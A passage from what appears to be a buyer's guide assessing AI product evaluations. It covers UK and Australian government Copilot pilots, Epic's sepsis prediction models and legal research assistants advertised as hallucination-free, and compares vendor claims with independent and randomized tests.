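About 36% of licence holders replied to the survey, and they were probably the keener users. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while usage records suggest that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. The average saving for all 20,000 licence holders would be about 18 minutes if the people who didn't reply saved half as much time as those who did, and about nine minutes if they saved none.

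### Australia's hour a day

The Australian trial was also large, though its exact size is unclear. The evaluation summary reports 5,765 licences in 56 agencies, while the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* reports more than 7,769 in almost 60. The trial cost more than A$1.2 million, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024).

That headline turns several estimates for separate tasks into one for the whole day. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights* puts the daily saving at 1.1 hours for summarizing information, 1.0 for first drafts, 0.9 for meeting minutes and 0.8 for searching. The savings for all nine tasks listed add up to more than six hours a day, which can't be what a typical participant saved, especially as only a third used Copilot every day. The agency says the figures are probably an upper bound, because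 they assume that staff do each task daily.

The calculation also used wide bands, so a respondent who chose "1–4" hours counted as 2.5 even if the true saving was 1. Staff had to spend some of the saved time checking and editing. Up to 7% of respondents said Copilot slowed a given task, most often preparing slides.

About 65% of managers in the final survey thought Copilot had improved their team's efficiency and quality. But in an earlier survey, 61% of managers couldn't confidently tell which work staff had produced with it, so their impressions are weak evidence.

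### Counting wasted work at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders for much more detail, in a diary they kept for one week in November 2024. For every task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence.

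The last two questions allowed the department to count time that Copilot had wasted. It started with a simple subtraction:

saving = estimated time without Copilot − time with Copilot

If staff didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department used a different rule:

saving = −(time with Copilot)

Suppose an analyst records three tasks. Each took one hour with Copilot, and she thinks each would have taken three hours without it.

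| Task | Did she use the result? | Would she have done it anyway? | Simple saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales summary | Yes | Yes | +2 hours | +2 hours |
| Forecast with obvious errors | No | Yes | +2 hours | −1 hour |
| Extra chart, made out of curiosity | Yes | No | +2 hours | −1 hour |
| **Average** | | | **+2 hours** | **0 hours** |

Copilot saved her no time overall. She saved two hours on the sales summary but spent two hours on a forecast she threw away and a chart she didn't need. Simple subtraction would wrongly show a saving of six hours.

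The real diaries show a similar effect. These are the average hours saved per task:

| Task | Diary entries | Simple saving | After adjusting for unused results | After also adjusting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
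| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

For data analysis, the saving per task falls from 2.0 hours to 1.7 when unused results count as a loss, and to 0.6 when tasks that staff would never have done by hand also count as a loss. The adjustment treats the estimated time without Copilot as zero for these tasks. Over 47 entries, it reduces the total saving by about 65 hours, or 1.4 hours per task. The saving for drafting hardly changes, because staff used most of the drafts and would have had to write those documents anyway.

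Across all the tasks with both figures, the adjustments cut the total saving by more than half, from about 1,390 hours to 600. The remaining saving is about 24 minutes per respondent per working day, close to the cross-government figure. This similarity doesn't confirm either number, because both depend on people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

The adjustment undervalues useful extra work, such as a record of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted. But it ignores the hours staff spent on training, and it can't correct bad guesses. Some respondents also made mistakes, such as entering minutes where the form asked for hours, and the department removed those entries when it found them.

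### Timing the same tasks with and without Copilot

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Each person did two of the four tasks. An analyst scored the outputs out of five without knowing which came from Copilot users.

| Task | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
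| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Summarizing two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Copilot users analysed data more slowly and less accurately than non-users, although the saving estimated from the diaries was 0.6 hours per task even after both adjustments. Diary respondents were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of the data analysis tasks they recorded. Copilot users made slides faster, but the slides were much worse. Only the results for summaries and emails clearly supported the diary findings.

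Only three Copilot users and three non-users did the Excel task. Even if Copilot made no difference, all three users would be slower than all three non-users by chance one time in 20. The non-users may also have been better at Excel already. The department rightly treats the observations as supplementary, but concludes that they suggest bias had little effect on the reported time savings. That conclusion is hard to accept when the data analysis result points in the opposite direction.

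The pilot didn't establish whether productivity rose. The evaluation collected little data on productivity because it wasn't a key aim. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement, but the department consulted only six of them.

### Users and non-users at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions was the only one of the five to survey a large comparison group. It invited all 3,549 licence holders and 9,300 staff in similar grades and business areas who had no licence. About 48% of the licence holders and 27% of the comparison group replied.

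The survey measured the time people spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. People answered in time bands, and the department used the lowest value in each band, so it counted 15 to 30 minutes as 15. It then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the difference in time spent between users and non-users who were alike in other recorded ways.

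| What the estimate adjusts for | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 |
| All of these, plus interest in AI | 19 |
| All of these, plus experience with AI tools | 19 |

Adjusting for enthusiasm nearly doubled the estimated benefit, from 10 minutes to 19. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI might spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy refining a search, so a simple comparison would hide part of Copilot's benefit. This is possible, but users answered the question about their original interest after months with the product, and the department accepts that the experience may have influenced their answers. If it did, the adjustment could introduce an error. The difference between 10 and 19 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the published interval of 17 to 22 minutes, which covers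 only chance variation.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The estimates for the eight tasks run from 9 minutes for summarizing meetings to 26 for searching, and their average is 19, so the headline figure appears to be the average saving per task, not the total for the day. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, which is implausibly large for a daily saving. When the survey asked users directly how much time they saved per day, 30% said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. By the cross-government trial's method, those answers give an average of about 37 minutes. The department's 19 minutes and the 26 found across government measure different things, so the lower figure is not a stricter estimate of the higher one.

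Some of the non-users may have been using other AI tools. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 1,265 UK civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those sometimes used tools their department hadn't given them. If non-users at Work and Pensions did the same, the comparison would understate the benefit of having an assistant over having none.

In the survey, users also reported being happier than non-users with their jobs and with the quality of their own work, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but nobody else assessed the work.

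### High expectations at the Australian Treasury

The Australian Treasury surveyed participants before and after its 14-week Copilot trial to compare their expectations with their experience. Beforehand, 85% of respondents expected Copilot to speed up their work. Afterwards, 49% said it had and 22% disagreed. The share with a negative view of using Copilot rose from zero to 21%.

Only 22% of respondents to the final survey had used Copilot at least four times a week. In short surveys during the trial, the share using it less than once a week or not at all rose from 24% to 40%. Participants complained of invented facts, difficulty writing good instructions and too little training. Some had used ChatGPT or an unrestricted version of Copilot at home and found them better, partly because the Treasury's security settings limited access to the internet.

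About 63% of respondents in the trial reported a positive effect on how they worked, mostly on simple administrative jobs. One participant estimated that Copilot had cut the time needed to compare three suppliers' quotes from six or seven hours to less than one, including checking the results.

Managers were less impressed. Of the 49 who replied, 80% saw no change in whether work arrived on time, and 59% saw no change in efficiency. Asking managers was a harder test than asking users about themselves, although managers may miss a benefit spread over many small tasks.

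### Volunteers, missing replies and guesses

Self-selection bias arises when the people who choose to join a pilot differ from those who will use the product later. At Work and Pensions, users and non-users were fairly similar in age, grade and job, but very different in their initial interest in Copilot. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a very strong one), the association between having a licence and initial interest was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for grade. In the Australian government-wide trial, 73% of respondents were optimistic about Copilot before the trial began, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*.

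A department can't assume that a product popular with 200 enthusiastic volunteers will suit the next 2,000 employees. But volunteers don't always inflate a pilot's results. The Treasury's volunteers may have been easier to disappoint because they expected so much.

Missing replies can add to the bias. The Treasury's evaluators heard that people who disliked Copilot had stopped engaging with the trial, and possibly with its surveys. At Business and Trade, staff randomly chosen to get a licence made up about 30% of licence holders but only 18% of diary respondents. Those who returned a diary were about as satisfied as the volunteers, but there were only about 54 of them.

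The Australian evaluation reports a margin of error within 5%, but that calculation assumes the respondents were a random sample. If satisfied users are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, a survey of 10,000 people will be as skewed as a survey of 100.

Self-report bias affects the answers of those who do reply. Few people know how long an email would have taken them without help, and a task that feels easier may also seem quicker. Users who wanted to keep the tool may also have rated it generously. The Work and Pensions survey went out while staff still had their Copilot licences, and 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The department acknowledges that this may have influenced their answers.

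The Department for Business and Trade could have avoided much of the self-selection problem by collecting the same diary data from a random group of staff without licences. It had given about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff, so comparing the two groups would have been a small randomized trial, as long as the department followed up the people who didn't reply. It could also have asked both groups for a diary before the pilot started, which would have provided a baseline that none of the UK evaluations had.

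### The Treasury's break-even of 13 minutes a week

The Treasury's evaluators didn't measure time saved, but they calculated how much a mid-level official would need to save to cover the cost of a licence:

break-even minutes per week = weekly cost of the licence ÷ cost of one minute of the official's time

The break-even point was about 13 minutes saved per week, or 0.6% of a 37.5-hour week. This implies that the licence costs about 0.6% of the official's salary, or about A$580 a year for someone earning A$100,000.

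The savings reported elsewhere are far higher. The UK's 26 minutes a day is 130 minutes a week, ten times the break-even, and an hour a day would be 23 times the break-even. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* made the same comparison and concluded that Copilot would pay for itself many times over wherever it did save an hour a day.

On these figures, the UK's self-reported time savings could be almost ten times too high and the licence would still be worth buying. The decision therefore depends on whether self-reports are at least that accurate. They might be for summaries and first drafts. For data analysis, though, the diaries showed a saving while the observed users were slower, and mistaking a loss of time for a saving matters however low the break-even point is.

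The calculation also leaves out the costs of training and unused licences. If an official spends five hours learning to use Copilot in the first year, the break-even rises to nearly 20 minutes a week. At Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week. If the others saved nothing, each active user would have to save about 20 minutes a week to cover everyone's licences, even before counting training.

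The Treasury's calculation assumes that officials move those 13 minutes from low-value to high-value work. At Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks. Some staff at Business and Trade used theirs for training or a lunchtime walk. This may benefit them, but it doesn't pay for the licence in the way the calculation assumes.

A pilot can't easily measure a saving as small as 13 minutes a week. If the time people spend on office tasks has a standard deviation of five hours a week across people, a randomized comparison would need about 8,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-minute difference, but only about 84 to detect a 130-minute one. A department with 170 licence applicants could therefore test the UK's claimed saving of 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes a week, by giving licences to half of them at random and measuring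 everyone's time in the same way. If it found no difference, it would have good reason to doubt the UK figure, but it couldn't rule out a smaller saving that would still cover the cost of the licence.

### How Microsoft presented the results

Microsoft described the UK trial as a "user perception study" and acknowledged that the results were self-reported. It still concluded that "AI can deliver measurable ROI [return on investment], fast", and said the time saved each year was equivalent to a full year's work by 1,130 civil servants. That figure appears to be based on the assumption that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as the 7,115 who replied, and would keep doing so all year.

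Writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, Puthucode said that Copilot was popular and "delivers significant productivity gains". According to the earlier Australian evaluation, most participants believed they were working faster, but their estimates might not reflect Copilot's actual effect on productivity.

### What the governments did next

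Microsoft says that nine of the 12 UK organizations kept their licences and that the UK government has since expanded to 31,000 licences. The company doesn't say which three gave theirs up or why the others kept theirs, so the renewals show that Copilot was popular with buyers but not that it saved 26 minutes a day.

The Department for Business and Trade removed its licences when the pilot ended, which disappointed many users. Its published evaluation left value for money to a separate assessment. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version. The free version can't search the department's own data, so the results of the paid version's trial don't apply to it.

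The Australian Treasury let participants keep their licences unless they asked to give them up. Its evaluators recommended that any wider rollout start small and favour staff who could show a likely benefit. The Digital Transformation Agency advised agencies to consider which products suited their own work, and did not recommend a single purchase for the whole government.

### Results from old versions

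These pilots mostly tested Copilot as it was in 2024. Microsoft released 60 updates during the Australian government-wide trial, and some agencies installed them later than others or not at all. Copilot agents became available partway through the UK trial, but the evaluation didn't cover them. The results are therefore of little use for judging current assistants, and even less for judging agents.

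A report can come out long after the test it describes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* was published in September 2026, but the trial of Redbox, an assistant built within the UK government, had ended in March 2025.

Copilot may no longer have the problems with spreadsheets that it had in 2024. A buyer that cares about data analysis can check by repeating the Department for Business and Trade's timed Excel task on the current version, with more than three people in each group and random assignment of who uses the assistant.

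## Independent tests set against vendor claims

A buyer that can't check a vendor's figures can look for independent tests. Researchers have tested a few commercial products, including a sepsis alert from Epic, the market leader in US hospital records, and legal research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Their results were often worse than the advertised ones. Much of the difference arose because the researchers and vendors measured different things.

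### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't detect sepsis until it is well advanced. In 2018 Epic released a model that reads a patient's record several times an hour and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

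In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at their own hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUROC was only 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, the results were roughly as follows:

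| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

### How one hospital could get 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities.

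The choice of time window matters just as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. They kept the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which of the model's scores counted.

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
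|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the model's score rises and triggers an alert at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. In the second row of the table, this alert counts as a success because it came 45 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but in the third row it doesn't count, because the doctor had already acted. In 85% of hospitalizations with sepsis, staff ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and the model used antibiotics as an input.

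Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model depended more on what doctors had already done.

The researchers got a better score than Epic's own when they used the widest window, but the model did slightly worse than guessing when they used the narrowest. The narrowest window is the most relevant to a hospital that wants to catch sepsis before its doctors do, although a low score there partly reflects how hard the task is.

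### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

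The argument about the threshold is weak. The hospital's committee had chosen a score of six, within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and would have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

The 183 patients are a better argument, because finding even a few more cases of a deadly condition may justify a lot of checking. But the model raised alerts in nearly 7,000 hospitalizations, about 38 for each of those patients. The benefit depends on staff still taking the alerts seriously after dozens that added nothing to what they already knew.

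### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic staff told researchers in a 2025 video meeting that the new version's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked this claim on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

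| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside test broadly confirmed the vendor's claim, and the new version did better than claimed at two sites. It outperformed the old version at all four health systems, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's original claim was therefore about right for at least one of them.

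The differences between sites are still large. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis after some time in hospital. The thresholds don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable then. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour (see the last column of the table). At Michigan, the test covered 70% of sepsis cases and the model detected 60% of those, which is only 42% of all cases. The excluded patients were already ill when they arrived, so no model could have given much warning, but a hospital planning its sepsis care has to include them.

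The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that were part of the study's definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

A silent trial avoids the problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used scores that the new version had produced silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 hospitalizations in three Massachusetts hospitals. They calculated the AUROC in two ways:

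- **By patient.** They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every correct one.
- **By prediction.** Every hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight. The AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

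The first method is the usual one, but it makes the model look more accurate than it is. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for those with sepsis, so they had less time to produce a high score by chance. The method also ignores false alarms in sepsis patients more than eight hours before onset. It suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watch list once per stay, but a ward where nurses get repeated alerts needs the second method.

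Local tuning may narrow the gap. At the four health systems with local tuning, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions, though they used a 12-hour window. In Massachusetts, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, more useful ones.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the Epic sepsis model, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. A hospital that reads a good result for the model should check which version it has.

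### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Courts have penalized lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant US legal research companies, sell AI assistants designed to prevent this. The assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software retrieves documents from the company's own database and a language model writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

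Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that the companies had offered no data to support these claims. The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later drop any that gave inconvenient results. The set included 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice; 70 questions about recent changes in the law or differences between courts; 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 that contained a false assumption.

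The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They called it incomplete if the product refused to answer, didn't address the question or cited no sources. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
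|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | More than 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 38% of the questions, and only half of those answers were accurate, although it looks about as good as Lexis+ AI if you read only the last column.

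LexisNexis's claim could be true in a narrow sense, because its links did lead to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer would have to read the case to discover the mistake, whereas an invented case is easy to spot because it isn't in the database.

The researchers chose many questions to expose known weaknesses, so a lawyer's ordinary work might produce fewer errors. But error rates were also high on the general research questions, so the trick questions don't account for the result. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written 350-word answers, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length could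 therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products.

### Which product the researchers tested

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of practical guides and templates. It didn't include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't the right tool for general legal research. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research three times without getting it.

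Thomson Reuters then provided it, and the researchers asked it the same questions. The share of accurate answers rose from 19% to 42%, but the product also hallucinated in a third of its answers. The company was right that the first comparison was unfair, but the fairer test did not support the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations.

One critic had tried the Westlaw product on a question that Ask Practical Law AI got wrong, about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had not. Westlaw's product spotted the false assumption. The critic's point was fair for that question, but the full test shows that one correct answer is weak evidence of a product's error rate.

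LexisNexis said that the researchers had defined hallucination too broadly and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate. It also pointed out it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI. The new version may have been better, but customers could not tell by how much because the company had published no benchmark results for either version.

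### Legal comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of human lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions. All four products outscored the lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, but struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. ChatGPT did well despite being a general assistant, so a law firm has reason to ask what a specialist tool would add.

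The products most law firms already had were missing from the benchmark. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and that vLex agreed to join but withdrew before publication. Because of these absences, the results can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved. vLex said the benchmark wasn't designed for tools like its own, which may be true. But if vendors can withdraw once they know their results, the published scores will tend to come from the products that did well.

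*From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed research on legal AI and concluded that products change faster than new evaluations appear. The studies also measure different things, from errors in commercial tools to whether law professors prefer an AI's answers to a colleague's. Newer models aren't always safer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

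Errors from specialist products still reach the courts. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters assistant, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court with 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most of the reported incidents involved general chatbots, not products sold for legal research.

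### Medical note-taking tools

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of tools that draft doctors' notes from consultations. The review supported one common selling point, as it found consistent benefits for documentation time and burnout among clinicians in outpatient care. It did not settle another, the accuracy of the notes, or whether the speech recognition worked equally well for speakers of different dialects.

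A clinic can therefore expect some relief for its doctors, but it has to check the notes itself for omissions as well as false statements.

### How often accuracy falls in a new setting

The sepsis and legal cases may not be typical. Researchers have more reason to test a product that is widely used or that they already doubt, and a large failure attracts more attention than a test that confirms the vendor's claims. But vendors can also refuse access or withdraw from a comparison, which hides some bad results.

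Abdelqader and colleagues write that testing a medical AI model on cases held back from its original dataset almost always overstates how well it will work elsewhere. They cite a review of 232 prediction models for COVID-19, nearly all of which had a high or unclear risk of bias. These ratings mean that the studies had weaknesses that could distort their results. They don't show that every model was less accurate when tried in a new hospital.

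Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and reported that tests at outside institutions and prospective tests, which use new patients, were uncommon. Only 13 of the publications recorded measures of workflow, and only 20 compared groups of patients. The shortage of prospective tests is more convincing than the shortage of outside ones, because the screening favoured records that mentioned features such as prospective testing or real-world use and dropped those whose main strength was testing at an outside institution.

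None of these reviews gives an average loss of accuracy, so a buyer can't subtract a standard amount from a vendor's figure. Doing so would also be unreliable. For the revised sepsis model, taking five points off Epic's range would have given 0.78 to 0.81, which is below the results at all four health systems and more than ten points below MetroHealth's.

### Four causes of the gaps

| Cause | Example | What a buyer can do |
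|---|---|---|
| Different patients or cases | The revised sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth | Test the product on its own recent cases |
| Different definition of the task | A legal citation links to a real case that doesn't support the answer | Decide what counts as success, then ask for results on that basis |
| Different product or version | LexisNexis updated Lexis+ AI just after the researchers tested it | Match the name and version in the test to those in the contract |
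| No published measurement | Thomson Reuters said hallucinations were close to zero | Ask how many cases the vendor tested and how many errors it found |

Vendors still make claims that buyers can't compare with independent results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* quotes Westlaw's promise of "current and thorough findings" from a single search of the laws of all 50 US states. The promise includes no figure for how many relevant laws the search may miss.

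A gap can also have several causes at once. The 2021 Michigan study used different patients and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so it can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap between its results and Epic's. A hospital can separate the two by scoring the model twice on the same local cases, once with the vendor's definition and once with its own.

Suppose a vendor advertises an AUROC of 0.83. If the hospital gets 0.82 using the vendor's definition but 0.65 using its own, the product works as advertised but doesn't do the job the hospital needs. If the hospital gets 0.65 with both definitions, the more likely cause is its patients, its data feed or the version it received. The hospital should then ask the vendor to investigate before signing, since the problem may be as easy to fix as the image format in Toronto.

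## Randomized trials in working conditions

A hospital that scores a sepsis model on its own records learns how often the model is right, but not whether patients or staff are better off with it. To learn that, it has to know what would have happened without the model. The government Copilot pilots couldn't establish this for Copilot, largely because most of their users had volunteered. A randomized trial avoids this problem because staff are assigned at random to work with or without the product, so both groups have similar proportions of keen and reluctant staff. Any remaining imbalance is due to luck, which a confidence interval takes into account.

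### Lotteries and staggered roll-outs

A buyer with fewer licences than applicants can assign them by lottery. Suppose a city has 100 licences and 240 applicants. It measures how long all 240 spend on email and documents for a month, draws 100 names, and keeps measuring everyone for three more months. The 140 people without licences are a comparison group that costs almost nothing. The city has to count every winner, including those who never open the product, because dropping them would bring back the self-selection that the lottery removed.

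The first month of measurement also reduces the number of people the trial needs:

people needed with a baseline = people needed without one × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between people's results before and during the trial. If r is 0.65, the number of people needed per group to detect a saving of 130 minutes a week falls from 84 to about 49.

If everyone will eventually get the product, the buyer can randomize the order in which people get it. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, did this with software that drafts medical notes. It was buying the licences anyway and couldn't give them to everyone at once, so it randomly sorted 66 clinicians into three waves over 24 weeks. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. The analysis has to adjust for the time of year, since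 more people have the product in later weeks. Once the last wave starts, nobody is left to compare with, so the design can miss effects that take a year to appear.

### Medical note-taking tools

Note-taking software like UW Health's is called an AI scribe. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the UW Health results, which first appeared in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two other scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

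| | UCLA | UW Health |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Design | Three random groups, two months | Three random waves, 24 weeks |
| Products | Microsoft's DAX Copilot; Nabla | Abridge |
| How often clinicians used them | DAX in 34% of visits, Nabla in 30% | 71% of notes (median) |
| Logged time on notes | Nabla 9.5% less; DAX no significant change | About 20 minutes a day less |
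| Well-being | Modest improvements with both | Lower burnout, no significant change in professional fulfilment |

At UCLA, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds among doctors with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the saving was due to Nabla. A pilot without a comparison group would have shown only the 41-second drop. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 23 seconds per note adds up to about eight minutes.

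Microsoft advertises in *Transform clinical workflows* that DAX saves five minutes per encounter, based on a survey of 879 clinicians who used it. Doctors at UCLA spent less than five minutes on the whole note, and the measured saving from DAX there was 1.7%, with a 95% interval from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase. Even a 9.4% saving would be about 25 seconds per note, or about 75 seconds for each visit in which a doctor used DAX. The survey may have covered work outside the note, but its respondents were estimating from memory. A newer figure, 4.15 minutes per patient at one US hospital system, comes from a Microsoft survey of 30 users, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI*.

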